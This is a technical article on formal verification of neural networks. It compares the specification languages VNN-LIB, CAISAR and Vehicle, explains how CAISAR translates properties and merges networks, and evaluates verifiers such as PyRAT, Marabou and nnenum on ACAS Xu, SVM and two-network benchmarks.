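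Some cases contain no inputs, and a similar certificate can show this. Suppose x₁ ≥ 0.5 and both ReLUs are off, so x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives 2x₁ ≤ 0. The first can be written as −2x₁ ≤ −1, and adding this gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible. The checker accepts a proof of the whole property only if the splits leave out no case and every final case has a valid certificate.

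*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions in these checks, so rounding cannot affect the result. It also proves that an impossible case with d variables needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, which helps keep certificates small.

Complete proofs can still become extremely large, taking up memory and slowing down the checker, because branch and bound may produce a huge number of cases. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a way to shrink these proofs that adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

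Producing proofs also forces verifiers to switch off any optimisation that their proof format doesn't cover. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this for methods that replace the network with a simpler one. Each proof shows that the property holds for the simpler network and, separately, that the simpler network covers everything the original can do. The paper uses Marabou together with CORA, which, like PyRAT, relies on zonotopes.

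PyRAT already computes non-negative multipliers for its constrained zonotopes, so it could probably produce certificates of this kind. The certificates would also have to justify the enclosure of every ReLU that PyRAT hadn't split. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require a checkable proof whenever a verifier reports that a property is true.

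## The properties that VNN-LIB and CAISAR can express

CEA-List considers the field's usual benchmarks biased towards a narrow class of problems, far removed from the needs of industrial users. The bias comes partly from the specification language, because a verifier can only check properties that the language can express.

### What engineers want to require

In the table, c(x) is the network's prediction for input x, such as the class with the best score, and conf(x) is the softmax probability of that prediction.

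| Property | Formula | Runs of a network |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output limits | for all x in X: N(x) ∈ Y | One |
| Local robustness around x₀ | for all x: ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ c(x) = c(x₀) | One |
| Agreement with a reference table | for all cells k and all x in C_k: −δ ≤ N(x) − T_k ≤ δ | One |
| Near-equality of two networks | for all x in X: −δ ≤ N₁(x) − N₂(x) ≤ δ | Two, same input |
| Chain of networks | for all x in X: N₂(N₁(x)) ∈ Y | Two, in sequence |
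| Fairness | for all x, x′ that differ only in a protected attribute: c(x) = c(x′) | Two, different inputs |
| Confidence-based robustness | for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε and conf(x) ≥ κ ⇒ c(x) = c(x′) | Two, different inputs |

Local robustness needs only one run because x₀ is a fixed image whose class is known before the proof starts. In the table property, C_k is the region of inputs that the k-th entry covers and T_k is the stored value. This property is a natural requirement for a network that replaces a lookup table, as in ACAS Xu, and Airbus has used a property of this kind. Near-equality matters when engineers compress a network to fit a small device and want it to behave like the original.

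Several properties, including fairness and monotonicity, compare two runs of the same network. For a loan decision, fairness could require that changing an applicant's sex never change the answer. Monotonicity requires that raising the applicant's income, with everything else fixed, never lower the score.

Robustness can also cover every pair of nearby inputs, instead of the neighbourhood of one image. Without further conditions, this property fails for any classifier that gives two different answers on a connected set of inputs, because the answer must change somewhere in the set and two inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. Confidence-based robustness avoids this by exempting inputs that the network classifies with low confidence and applying only to those with high confidence, where a nearby change of answer is a real fault.

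The softmax in conf(x) contains exponentials, which makes the condition non-linear, but a linear condition can replace it. If the chosen class has probability at least κ, its score exceeds every other score by at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)), which is about 2.2 for κ = 0.9. Some inputs that meet this linear condition have confidence below κ, so the linear version of the property covers more inputs and is harder to prove, but proving it also proves the original.

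*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) sorts properties differently, by whether they rest on the geometry of the data, cover all possible inputs, or depend on what the inputs mean. This helps identify where a requirement comes from, but the number of runs a property involves matters more for choosing a language.

### The limits of VNN-LIB 1.0

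Alberti and colleagues summarise what a VNN-LIB 1.0 file can state in one formula. With fixed numbers a, b, c and d for the limits, it is

for all x: a ≤ x ≤ b ⇒ c ≤ N(x) ≤ d and N(x)_p ≤ N(x)_k for every k in K.

In the VNN-LIB formula, the inputs lie in a box, the outputs lie in another box, and one output is no larger than certain others. This is slightly too narrow, since competition files can also combine several such cases with "or". But the only variables are still the inputs and outputs of one network in one run. Near-equality, chains, fairness and confidence-based robustness all need a second set of variables.

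The usual workaround has been to merge the networks into one ONNX file before verification. Roy and colleagues object that a verifier then cannot reuse the bounds from one copy of a network for another copy, and that it checks a different file from the one engineers deploy.

Files in this format are also long because each variable stands for a single number. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, an image with 792 input values needs 1,584 limits, two per value, and the whole file runs to a couple of thousand lines for a property that takes one line of mathematics. The format has no way to refer to a set of images, so a thousand images need a thousand such descriptions.

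Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, and verifiers came to accept incompatible variants of it. The meaning of a VNN-LIB file also depends on ONNX, whose documentation is vague in places. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, it defines a convolution only as an operator that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output".

### The embedding gap

For ACAS Xu property 1, an engineer writes 55,947 feet, but the network receives a rescaled number. Training works better when all inputs have a similar scale, so a separate piece of code first subtracts an average from each input and divides by a typical range. An output o stands for the score 373.95o + 7.519, so the limit of 1500 becomes

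(1500 − 7.519)/373.95 ≈ 3.991.

If somebody retrains the network with a scale factor of 400 but keeps the old VNN-LIB file, the file's limit of 3.991 would correspond to a score of about 1604, and the verifier would produce a valid proof of a property that nobody intended to check.

The distance between the quantities in a requirement and the numbers in a network is called the embedding gap. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) describes the complete component as u(N(e(x))), where e turns real-world quantities into network inputs and u turns the network's outputs back into real-world quantities. Engineers want a property to hold for the complete component, but verifiers usually check only N.

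The gap is wider for discrete inputs, such as a yes/no answer encoded as 1 or 0. Most specifications allow the whole interval from 0 to 1, because treating the two values separately doubles the number of cases for every such input. A proof over the interval is still valid because it covers both values, but a counterexample at 0.97 does not correspond to any real situation.

### CAISAR's language

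CAISAR's specifications are in WhyML, a typed language in which users can define their own functions and predicates and reuse them. Its ordinary types include integers, floating-point numbers and truth values. CAISAR adds vectors, which are lists of a fixed length, and models. The main additions are these:

- `read_model` loads a network from a file.
- `m @@ v` is the output vector of network m on input vector v.
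- `v[i]` is element i of vector v, counting from 0, and `length v` is the number of elements.
- `read_dataset` loads labelled examples from a CSV file, a plain-text table.

Users combine these with "and", "or", "implies", "for every" and "there exists". `@@` returns an ordinary vector, so users can chain two networks by writing `second @@ (first @@ x)`. Local robustness is a predicate in CAISAR's library, and one specification can apply it to every example in a dataset.

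The following specification requires a compressed network to stay within 0.125 of the original. It restates an example from Alberti and colleagues with new names, and leaves out the lines that import library definitions:

```
1  goal compression_is_harmless:
2    let full  = read_model "full.onnx" in
3    let small = read_model "small.onnx" in
4    let tol   = (0.125:t) in
5    forall x. has_length x 5 ->
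6      (forall k. 0 <= k < length x -> 0.0 .<= x[k] .<= 1.0) ->
7      let p = full @@ x in
8      let q = small @@ x in
9      .- tol .<= p[0] .- q[0] .<= tol
```

Line 1 names the statement to prove. Lines 2 and 3 load the two networks and give them short names.

Line 4 sets the tolerance, and `t` is the type of floating-point numbers. The value 0.125 is exactly 1/8, which a computer can store without rounding. By contrast, the 7.519 from the rescaling formula is written with 50 digits after the decimal point in the CAISAR specification of ACAS Xu.

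Line 5 introduces an arbitrary vector x and assumes that it has five elements. The arrow means "implies". Line 6 adds the assumption that every element lies between 0 and 1. The operator `<=` compares integers such as the index k, and `.<=` compares floating-point numbers such as the elements of x, so the type checker can catch a mix-up.

Lines 7 and 8 run both networks on the same x. Line 9 requires their first outputs to differ by at most 0.125. If the original gives 0.70, the compressed network may give 0.60 but not 0.55.

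Line 9 concerns only the first output. Even if every output met the same limit, the two networks could still choose different advisories. Suppose each network chooses the advisory with the lowest score, and the original gives two advisories scores of 1.00 and 1.10. The compressed network could score them 1.12 and 0.98. Each score has changed by only 0.12, but the compressed network chooses the second advisory instead of the first. This cannot happen if the original network's lowest score is more than 0.25 below the next lowest. An engineer who needs both networks to choose the same advisory should therefore require equal choices, which Cordeiro and colleagues list as a separate form of equivalence.

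For compressed networks in particular, version 4.0 of CAISAR, from June 2025, added support for the operations that quantised networks use.

CAISAR can also express property 1 in the original units. Alberti and colleagues define a program that rescales the inputs, runs the network and converts the score back, using one short function for each conversion. The precondition requires the intruder to be distant and slow, measured in feet and feet per second, and the postcondition requires the result to be at most 1500. An aviation engineer can check those figures without knowing how the network was trained.

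### Statements that CAISAR cannot pass on

WhyML can express properties that the verifiers behind it cannot process. Girard-Satabin and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that it could state causal fairness and differential privacy, because both have mathematical definitions. But a property that no verifier can process serves only as documentation. According to the release announcement *CAISAR release 2.0, a platform for characterizing AI safety and robustness*, users could write properties of several networks in earlier versions, but CAISAR could not turn them into queries.

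CAISAR also requires the length of every vector to be specified in advance, because it creates a separate variable for each element. For example, it replaces "for every x with five elements" with five variables, x[0] to x[4]. Users therefore have to replace a requirement on sentences of any length with a separate requirement for each length up to some maximum.

Alternating quantifiers are a deeper problem. For example, a bank might want every rejected applicant to have a way to succeed: for every rejected x, there exists a change d of limited size such that the network accepts x + d. For an ordinary property, a verifier searches for one input that violates it. A counterexample to the bank's property would be an applicant for whom *no* permitted change works, so checking even one candidate requires a proof about all permitted changes. CAISAR does not directly support such statements because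 the verifiers it calls expect a query without quantifiers. "There exists" causes no difficulty when it ranges over a short list, such as the five advisories, because one can write it out with "or".

WhyML has multiplication and division, but the queries must be linear in the unknown quantities. ONNX supports "if" conditions, but few verifiers do, so Alberti and colleagues left them out of their translation.

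### Vehicle

The closest alternative to CAISAR is Vehicle, a specification language that an international group developed to bridge the embedding gap. Vehicle is more strictly typed than WhyML, where the user has to remember to write the length of x as an assumption. In Vehicle, the length is part of the type, so the type checker rejects a four-element vector for a five-input network before verification starts.

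Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate it on a simulated car with a neural controller. The controller receives the car's current and previous distances from the middle of the road, x and y, and returns a change of velocity v. If both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25 metres, it must satisfy

−1.25 < v + 2x − y < 1.25.

The network actually receives x₀ = (x + 4)/8 and x₁ = (y + 4)/8. Vehicle substitutes x = 8x₀ − 4 and y = 8x₁ − 4, which turns the requirement into

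2.75 < v + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25,

with both inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625. Nobody would recognise a road in these numbers, and the user never has to see them. Vehicle changes the property and leaves the network as it is, whereas CAISAR makes the rescaling part of the network.

Vehicle also has two capabilities that Alberti and colleagues do not describe for CAISAR. It can turn a specification into a training objective that measures how badly a network violates it, though training on this objective does not guarantee that the network will satisfy the specification. It can also export the verified property to Agda, an interactive theorem prover, in which a person builds a proof and the computer checks each step. Daggitt and colleagues used this to prove that the car never leaves a road 6 metres wide, provided that the wind never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never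 off by more than 0.25. Agda accepts Vehicle's result without rechecking the network, as long as a digital fingerprint shows that the network file has not changed.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) extends this export beyond Agda. *Vancomycert* (2026) applies Vehicle to a drug delivery system and states the properties in ordinary clinical units. The specification reads the averages and ranges used for rescaling from an external file. It takes fixed facts about a patient as parameters, so the same specification works for every patient.

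Both the *Vehicle* paper and Cordeiro and colleagues credit only Vehicle with addressing the embedding gap. Girard-Satabin and Lemesle of CEA-List co-wrote the second paper, so the criticism of CAISAR did not come only from its competitors. CAISAR's version of ACAS Xu in feet has since addressed much of this criticism. Vehicle is still ahead for proofs about a whole system, such as showing that the car stays on its road.

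Vehicle is also limited by what verifiers can handle. In the version that Daggitt and colleagues describe, Marabou is the only verifier, and Vehicle rejects non-linear constraints and alternating quantifiers with an error message that identifies their source. CAISAR can run the same specification on several verifiers, which helps when one is too slow or gives a wrong result.

### VNN-LIB 2.0

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in mid-December 2025, and verifiers first competed on it in 2026. Since a file can now declare several networks, the compression example fits in one. Without the version header, the description of a counterexample looks like this:

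```
(declare-network full
  (declare-input X float32 [5])
  (declare-output P float32 [1]))
(declare-network small
  (declare-input Z float32 [5])
  (declare-output Q float32 [1]))
(assert (== X[0] Z[0]))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[0]) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (or (> (- P[0] Q[0]) 0.125)
            (> (- Q[0] P[0]) 0.125)))
```

The other four inputs each need two assertions like those about X[0], which makes 11 assertions in all. A colour image with 3,072 values would need 6,145. For a chain of networks, the file would instead equate the outputs of one network with the inputs of the next.

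To express fairness or monotonicity, a VNN-LIB file declares the same network twice and marks the second declaration `equal-to` the first. Networks with the same structure but different weights, for example before and after retraining, are marked `isomorphic-to`. From either mark, a verifier can detect that it may be able to transfer bounds from one network to the other, which merging the files prevented. A VNN-LIB file can also restrict values at a named hidden node. CAISAR's published language has no operation for this, since `@@` gives access only to the final output.

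Specification writers can declare every input and output as `real` instead of a type such as `float32`, which lets a verifier ignore the deployed program's rounding. Many verifiers already relied on this assumption, and the declaration makes it explicit. The types are strict, so comparing a 32-bit number with an 8-bit integer is an error. Specification writers can therefore compare a network with its quantised version only if both produce outputs of the same type or the outputs are declared as `real`.

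The VNN-LIB grammar allows the product of two variables, which is non-linear, but has no division or exponential, so users cannot write a softmax directly. Ladner and colleagues list non-linear operations among the innovations, while Roy and colleagues say in one place that the operations are the same as before and in another that non-linear arithmetic is an advanced new feature. Verifiers may support only part of the language, and the standard includes a way for them to report which part.

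According to Ladner and colleagues, four benchmarks in the extended track of the 2026 competition existed only in the new format. They include a monotonicity benchmark for ACAS Xu and one with non-linear properties of a cruise control. The four benchmarks have 50 instances each, so they account for only 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances.

### What CAISAR still adds

Before VNN-LIB 2.0, CAISAR's most obvious advantage over VNN-LIB was that it could express properties of several networks. Any verifier that supports the new format can now take such properties directly. Several people from CEA-List, including Girard-Satabin, Alberti and Lemesle, made suggestions for the standard.

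The remaining differences mostly affect the person who writes the specification. VNN-LIB 2.0 has no quantifiers, reusable definitions or datasets. Line 6 of the CAISAR example stays the same length whether x has five elements or 3,072, while the VNN-LIB file grows with the size of the input. CAISAR also negates the property automatically. A mistake in negating it by hand is easy to miss in a file with thousands of lines.

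A user could close the embedding gap by hand in VNN-LIB 2.0, at least for a simple rescaling. They could multiply an output by 373.95, add 7.519 and compare the result with 1500, instead of comparing the output itself with 3.991. But they would have to repeat the conversion in every constraint, whereas in CAISAR they write it once and a reviewer only has to check it once.

CAISAR also accepts models other than neural networks, including support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and gradient-boosted trees (which combine many small decision trees).

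The two languages could work well together, with people writing properties in CAISAR's language and verifiers reading them in VNN-LIB 2.0. The translation that Alberti and colleagues describe still merges several networks into one, so both of Roy and colleagues' objections to merged files apply to it. If CAISAR passed the networks on separately, verifiers could share bounds between the networks and check the files that engineers deploy.

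Confidence-based properties are not yet routine in either language. In March 2025, CEA advertised an internship, *Confidence-based safety properties in CAISAR H/F*, for a student to design and build support for these properties. Later that year, Alberti and colleagues still listed them as future work.

### "A pedestrian is present"

These languages can express a property only if someone can define it formally. A car maker would like to prove that a network detects every pedestrian, in any weather and from any camera angle. The formula would begin "for every image that contains a pedestrian", but no one can define that set of pixel values. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) adds that the attempt would be circular, because anyone with an exact rule for finding pedestrians in an image would already have solved the problem the network is meant to solve.

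Their answer is to bring a simulator into the property. Car makers already train and test networks on artificial images, which a simulator g generates from a list of settings s: the road, the weather, the number of pedestrians and their positions. The settings say where the pedestrians are, so the requirement becomes

for all s in S: Φ(s, N(g(s))),

where Φ could say that the network reports a pedestrian whenever s contains one. They proved a property of this form for a toy version of a car's perception system.

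Such a proof covers every image that the simulator can produce, far more than tests could. Its value depends on how realistic the simulator is, because it covers only those images. The verifier also has to analyse the simulator together with the network, and a realistic simulator may have thousands or millions of settings.

Using a neural network as the simulator is one way to make that analysis easier. The competition's cGAN benchmark does something similar. One network generates a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance and a second network processes it, forming a chain with only five inputs. But the generator learned from examples, and nothing guarantees that its pictures are right.

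*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposes instead that a specification use a model that describes an object by its visible parts and their arrangement, because logical formulas suit symbols better than pixels. People can read and criticise such a model, but it still has to learn some of its details from examples. A network could therefore satisfy the specification and miss a pedestrian whom the model also fails to recognise.

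Daggitt and colleagues concede that Vehicle does not easily apply to vision. The most practical course may be to require separately that the car detects all pedestrians and that it avoids all those it has detected, as the CAMUS paper does before it turns to simulators. Avoidance concerns positions and speeds, much as ACAS Xu does, and users can specify it in metres in CAISAR or Vehicle. Evidence for detection on real roads would still have to come from tests and statistics.

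## How CAISAR translates a specification and runs the verifiers

A CAISAR property can use feet or metres and refer to several networks, but most verifiers take a single ONNX file and a VNN-LIB file that constrains that network's inputs and outputs. To convert the property into this form, CAISAR simplifies the logical formula as far as it can and moves the remaining arithmetic into the network.

### From WhyML to a plain formula

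Why3 first parses the specification file and checks its types. If the specification contains a program, as the version of ACAS Xu property 1 in feet does, Why3 then generates a formula expressing that the program's result satisfies the postcondition whenever the inputs satisfy the precondition.

Why3 has no notion of a neural network, and CAISAR's additions to the language, such as `read_model` and `@@`, have no definition in WhyML. CAISAR gives them a meaning by evaluating them with a modified version of Why3's interpretation engine. Take the compression example, where the first outputs of two networks may differ by at most 0.125 on any five inputs between 0 and 1:

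1. `read_model` loads the two ONNX files.
2. `has_length x 5` lets CAISAR replace the vector x with five variables, x₀ to x₄.
3. `length x` becomes 5, so the condition on every index k turns into five pairs of limits.
4. CAISAR can't compute the networks' outputs, because x has no fixed value, so it leaves each network in the formula as a function applied to the five variables.

The result has no vectors, indices or file names left in it. With nn1 for the original network and nn2 for the compressed one, it is

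for all x₀, …, x₄ in [0, 1]: −0.125 ≤ nn1(x₀, …, x₄)₀ − nn2(x₀, …, x₄)₀ ≤ 0.125.

Step 2 fails if the user forgets to give the length of x. Since version 2.0 (June 2024), CAISAR has explicitly requested the missing condition when this happens.

CAISAR removes references to datasets in the same way. If a specification requires local robustness for every example in a CSV file, CAISAR repeats the condition for each row and fills in that row's numbers and label.

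### Networks as graphs

CAISAR stores models in its Neural Intermediate Representation (NIR), a graph format very close to ONNX. Each node holds an operation, the shapes of its inputs and outputs, and the number type it works on. NIR covers only part of version 13 of the ONNX operator set.

CAISAR can build such a graph from an ONNX file, an NNet file, or a support vector machine exported from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. It still handles gradient-boosted trees separately. It can also write the graph out as an ONNX file or as logical formulas. Since a subtraction in the specification and a layer of a network are both nodes, CAISAR can attach one to the other.

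### Two networks become one

The formula for the compression example still mentions two networks, so it doesn't fit into a VNN-LIB 1.0 file. CAISAR therefore builds a third network, nn3, out of the first two:

| Part of nn3 | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Input | The five numbers x₀ to x₄ |
| All the nodes of nn1 | The original network's outputs on x |
| All the nodes of nn2 | The compressed network's outputs on the same x |
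| Two Gather nodes | The first output of each |
| Sub node | The difference between the two |
| Concat node | The list of nn3's outputs, here just the difference |

If nn1 gives 0.70 and nn2 gives 0.60, nn3 gives 0.10. The property is now

for all x in [0, 1]⁵: −0.125 ≤ nn3(x)₀ ≤ 0.125,

which concerns one output of one network. CAISAR's source code writes the merged graph to a temporary ONNX file, and the property file only has to describe a counterexample: five inputs between 0 and 1, with an output below −0.125 or above 0.125.

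The same technique handles the other cases. For a chain of networks, CAISAR feeds the output of the first into the second. For ACAS Xu in feet, it adds nodes before the network to rescale the inputs and nodes after it to convert the score back.

CAISAR can convert only part of WhyML into the graph this way. An early version of the code converts arithmetic, but if a term contains a conditional or logical connective, it stops with "not implemented yet", and it treats a quantifier inside a term as a user error.

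CAISAR also changes the property slightly by converting strict inequalities to non-strict ones. Girard-Satabin warns about this in *Fixed supported solver links, added VNN-LIB warning and added cmdline options*, a change to the manual, and explains that Marabou, PyRAT and α,β-CROWN don't accept strict inequalities. He concedes that the conversion is incorrect in general but calls it common practice. When a query describes counterexamples, the conversion can make a verifier report a counterexample that isn't one, but it can't make the verifier prove a false property. For example, an output of exactly 0.125 satisfies the property above, but the converted query counts it as a violation.

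A bigger question is whether nn3 means the same as the specification, because the verifier now proves something about a file that CAISAR generated. Users can save that file with `--onnx-out-dir` and look at its graph in a viewer. Roy and colleagues point out that nobody could formally prove a tool like CAISAR correct while VNN-LIB had no mathematical definition. They have since defined version 2.0 in Agda, so such a proof is now possible.

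### A support vector machine as a graph

In training, a support vector machine (SVM) picks out some of the examples near the border between two classes, the support vectors, and gives each a coefficient c. To classify a new input x, it measures how x relates to each support vector S, written x ⊗ S, optionally applies a non-linear function f, and adds everything up:

d = i + Σ c₁ₗ f(x ⊗ S₁ₗ) − Σ c₂ₗ f(x ⊗ S₂ₗ),

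where the first sum runs over the support vectors of class 1, the second over those of class 2, and i is a constant. A positive d means class 1 and a negative d means class 2.

With more than two classes, the SVM makes one such comparison for every pair and counts how many each class wins. Three classes need three comparisons. Let s₁₂ be 1 if class 1 beats class 2 and −1 if it loses, and define s₁₃ and s₂₃ likewise. The numbers of wins are

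v₁ = 1 + ½(s₁₂ + s₁₃), v₂ = 1 + ½(s₂₃ − s₁₂), v₃ = 1 − ½(s₁₃ + s₂₃).

If class 1 wins both its comparisons and class 3 beats class 2, this gives 2, 0 and 1.

In the linear case, where f leaves its input unchanged, every step except finding the sign is a matrix multiplication with an added constant. The SVM is a small neural network with the sign function in place of ReLU, so any verifier that supports the sign function can analyse it. Zonotopes represent the steps before the signs exactly, so PyRAT loses precision only on comparisons whose result changes within the permitted inputs. Ten classes require 45 comparisons, but a robustness proof may need only nine of them. If the original class wins all nine of its own comparisons on every permitted input, each other class has lost at least one and can't have more than eight wins.

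CAISAR 4.0, released in June 2025, was the first version that could convert SVMs completely into NIR. Version 5.0 added the radial basis function, a common non-linear choice for f.

### The verifiers

Girard-Satabin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that CAISAR supports many verifiers because none of them handles every problem efficiently, but together they cover more. The table lists the tools named in CAISAR's papers and manual.

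| Tool | Method | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | Zonotopes and other domains, with branch and bound | Sigmoids and similar functions, and good rules for splitting inputs |
| Marabou | SMT-style search that delays case distinctions | Completeness on piecewise-linear networks |
| nnenum | Enclosures that it refines where necessary | Speed on small ReLU networks |
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds on a GPU | Large image networks |
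| SAVer | Reachability analysis for SVMs | Direct and very fast analysis of SVMs |
| cvc5, Alt-Ergo, Z3 | General-purpose SMT solvers | Independent checks by tools not designed for networks |
| AIMOS | Tests with transformed inputs | Evidence where a proof is out of reach |

The general-purpose solvers can't read ONNX, so CAISAR translates the whole network into SMT-LIB, their standard input language. According to the manual at the time of Girard-Satabin's change, only cvc5 of these solvers had been tried.

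CAISAR's configuration file has an entry for each tool with the command to run. CAISAR fills in placeholders for the property file, the network file and the time limit. The entry for PyRAT on ACAS Xu in physical units, for example, selects zonotopes, switches on input splitting and ranks the inputs by their coefficients, presumably using ReCIPH. A second file, the "driver", describes the theories that the tool understands. It also converts the tool's output back into Why3's internal form, as Girard-Satabin and colleagues explain in an early guide to adding solvers. The user sees "Valid", "Invalid", "Unknown" or "Timeout" whichever tool produced the answer.

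In 2022, Girard-Satabin and colleagues planned for CAISAR to choose suitable verifiers itself and to pass results between them, so that one tool might tighten bounds for another. They expected this to be its main difference from DNNV, which also runs many verifiers on one specification but keeps their answers separate. They described launching several solvers on one task as an existing feature, but according to the later manual, each run can use only one verifier, and running several together is future work. In 2025, Alberti and colleagues were still developing rules for choosing a verifier, based on which tool had worked best for similar properties and models.

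So the choice of verifier is still largely up to the user. Version 5.0 made this choice a little easier by adding `--prover-precision`, a single option that trades speed for precision in all the supported verifiers.

### ACAS Xu in physical units

Alberti and colleagues presented the current system at a conference in Paris in November 2025, with three small evaluations. The first uses the ten ACAS Xu properties in two forms. In the normalised form, the numbers in the property are already rescaled and the verifier gets the original network. In the other, the property is in physical units and CAISAR builds the rescaling into the network.

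The test pairs each property with one network, so there are only ten problems in each form. They ran four programs, counting Marabou's C++ version and its Python wrapper, maraboupy, separately. The table counts the properties on which each gave a definite answer, right or wrong:

| Program | Normalised | Physical units |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 10 | 7 (3 crashes) |
| maraboupy | 8 (2 timeouts) | 4 (6 timeouts) |
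| Marabou | 7 (2 timeouts, 1 crash) | 0 (10 crashes) |
| PyRAT | 6 (4 timeouts) | 2 (8 timeouts) |

PyRAT proved properties 1, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 10 in normalised form. In physical units, it proved property 1 in 11 seconds instead of 8 and property 2 in 38 seconds instead of 19. It timed out on the other eight, including property 10, which had taken 13 seconds in normalised form. Most of its timeouts came after 246 seconds.

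Embedded rescaling can't have caused the four timeouts in normalised form, because that form doesn't use it. In 2025, PyRAT settled all but one of the competition's ACAS Xu problems under a shorter time limit, but it ran on a powerful machine with settings chosen by its developers. A CAISAR user with an ordinary computer and a ready-made configuration may get considerably worse results from PyRAT than its competition scores suggest.

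Alberti and colleagues attribute the slowdown with physical units to the way CAISAR splits vectors into individual numbers. The edited network picks out each of the five inputs, subtracts its average, divides by its range and joins the results back into a vector, instead of handling all the inputs in one matrix operation. For an image with 3,072 inputs, normalizing each input separately would produce thousands of small operations.

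The mathematics doesn't require any of them. If m is the list of averages, r the list of ranges, and W and b the weights and biases of the first layer, then

W((x − m)/r) + b = W′x + b′,

where W′ is W with each column divided by the corresponding range, and b′ = b − W(m/r). The rescaling can disappear into the first layer, and the network would have the same number of nodes as before. A simplification of this kind, in CAISAR or in PyRAT, ought to recover much of the lost speed.

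If PyRAT uses ReCIPH, the change of units shouldn't affect how it splits the inputs either. Converting an input to feet multiplies the width of its interval by r and divides its weight in the output by r, so its score stays the same. The widest-interval rule would choose poorly, favoring the distances because they run to tens of thousands in feet while the angles stay in single digits.

Slower individual passes are probably only part of the explanation, though. Property 2 took twice as long in physical units. Even allowing for a few seconds of startup time in each run, a similar slowdown would have left property 10 well within the time limit. PyRAT may also have needed more passes, perhaps because its own simplifications don't work as well on the edited graph.

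nnenum coped much better. On the seven properties that it settled in both forms, it took 4 to 6 seconds with normalised inputs and 4 to 9 seconds in physical units. The cost of CAISAR's translation therefore depends heavily on the verifier behind it, which is a good argument for having several.

### Contradictory answers from Marabou

Running the same specification on several tools also exposed errors. Marabou, PyRAT and nnenum proved the normalised form of property 10, but maraboupy reported it false, even though Marabou and maraboupy are supposed to be two ways of using the same verifier. CAISAR hadn't edited the network for this form, so its graph editing is an unlikely cause.

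maraboupy also contradicted itself. It proved properties 4, 5 and 9 in normalised form and then reported them false in physical units. Together with property 10, these were its only answers in physical units, and nnenum proved all four properties in both forms. All four of maraboupy's "false" verdicts are therefore probably wrong.

An earlier version of the paper suggests one possible cause of the self-contradictions. CAISAR writes its specifications with 64-bit numbers, while the ACAS Xu networks, including those CAISAR generates, use 32-bit numbers. A small rounding difference could make a property that barely holds fail. Marabou's code for reading ONNX files, which has separate C++ and Python versions, is another possible cause. Marabou's public issue list includes a February 2024 report that the two versions gave different results on a network with max-pooling. The ACAS Xu networks have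 no max-pooling, so that fault can't explain these contradictions.

Running the network on each reported counterexample would show whether maraboupy is wrong. A false alarm only wastes an engineer's time, but a tool that misreads a network could just as easily report a false property as proven. A user with only maraboupy would have had no warning of this.

Alberti and colleagues write that CAISAR uses existing tools without modifying them, but *Artifact for CAV submission 169* (2025), the package for reproducing an earlier round of the experiments, patches both Marabou and nnenum. Marabou required inputs to have identical shapes, and nnenum rejected graphs that use the network's input more than once, which nn3 does by design. According to the package's notes, patching the tools "somewhat contradicts" the claim that they are unmodified. The patches change only how the tools read a network,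 not their proof methods, but a user who installs the standard versions may run into the same restrictions.

### Support vector machines

The second evaluation tests the conversion of SVMs against SAVer, a verifier built for SVMs. The model is a linear SVM from SAVer's developers that classifies handwritten digits. Alberti and colleagues checked its local robustness around ten images, using SAVer directly and PyRAT through CAISAR.

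SAVer and PyRAT gave the same result for all ten images, with eight robust and two not. SAVer took 45 milliseconds on average and PyRAT 20.2 seconds, about 450 times as long. PyRAT's times ranged only from 18.6 to 22.0 seconds and did not differ between true and false properties. This suggests that most of the time goes to fixed overhead, such as converting and loading the model, which would be easier to reduce than time spent on difficult proofs.

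The agreement is some evidence that the conversion is right, since a wrong sign or a miscounted vote would probably have changed at least one verdict. But the sample is only ten images, and SAVer reached a definite answer on all of them, so it doesn't show how PyRAT performs when SAVer is inconclusive. The package contains 90 more images that anyone can run.

SAVer is the better tool if the only goal is to check whether a linear SVM is robust, but it can't check other kinds of properties, and its development seems to have stopped. With NIR, a specification can involve both the SVM and a neural network.

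### Properties of two networks

The third evaluation has two properties, one of which chains two networks. The first network processes each input from a dataset, whose values may each change by up to 0.01, and the second network must still classify the result correctly. PyRAT and nnenum both timed out after an hour. maraboupy returned "Invalid", most likely because it found a counterexample, but given its results on ACAS Xu, that verdict needs checking. The C++ version of Marabou couldn't be used because it doesn't support some of the operations in the merged network.

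The other property is the near-equality of nn1 and nn2, and every verifier timed out on it.

Near-equality is hard for zonotopes even in the most trivial case, when a network is compared with itself. Take the two-input network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with inputs in [−1, 1]. Its zonotope enclosure is 1 + ε₁ + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄. The second copy in the merged graph gets new symbols for its ReLUs, so its enclosure is 1 + ε₁ + ½ε₅ + ½ε₆. In the difference, the shared input symbol cancels and leaves

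½(ε₃ + ε₄ − ε₅ − ε₆),

which ranges over [−2, 2]. The true difference is always 0, but a single pass can't even prove that it is below 1.

Splitting the input intervals tightens the bound, but slowly. If PyRAT cuts each interval into eight equal parts, at most one ReLU per copy is unstable in any of the 64 boxes, and the bound on the difference falls to 0.125, just enough for the tolerance in the example. The same grid over five inputs would have 8⁵ = 32,768 boxes, and networks of a useful size have far more ReLUs. A verifier that used the relation between the two copies could avoid most of this work, but the merged file doesn't record that relation.

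### What users gain and lose

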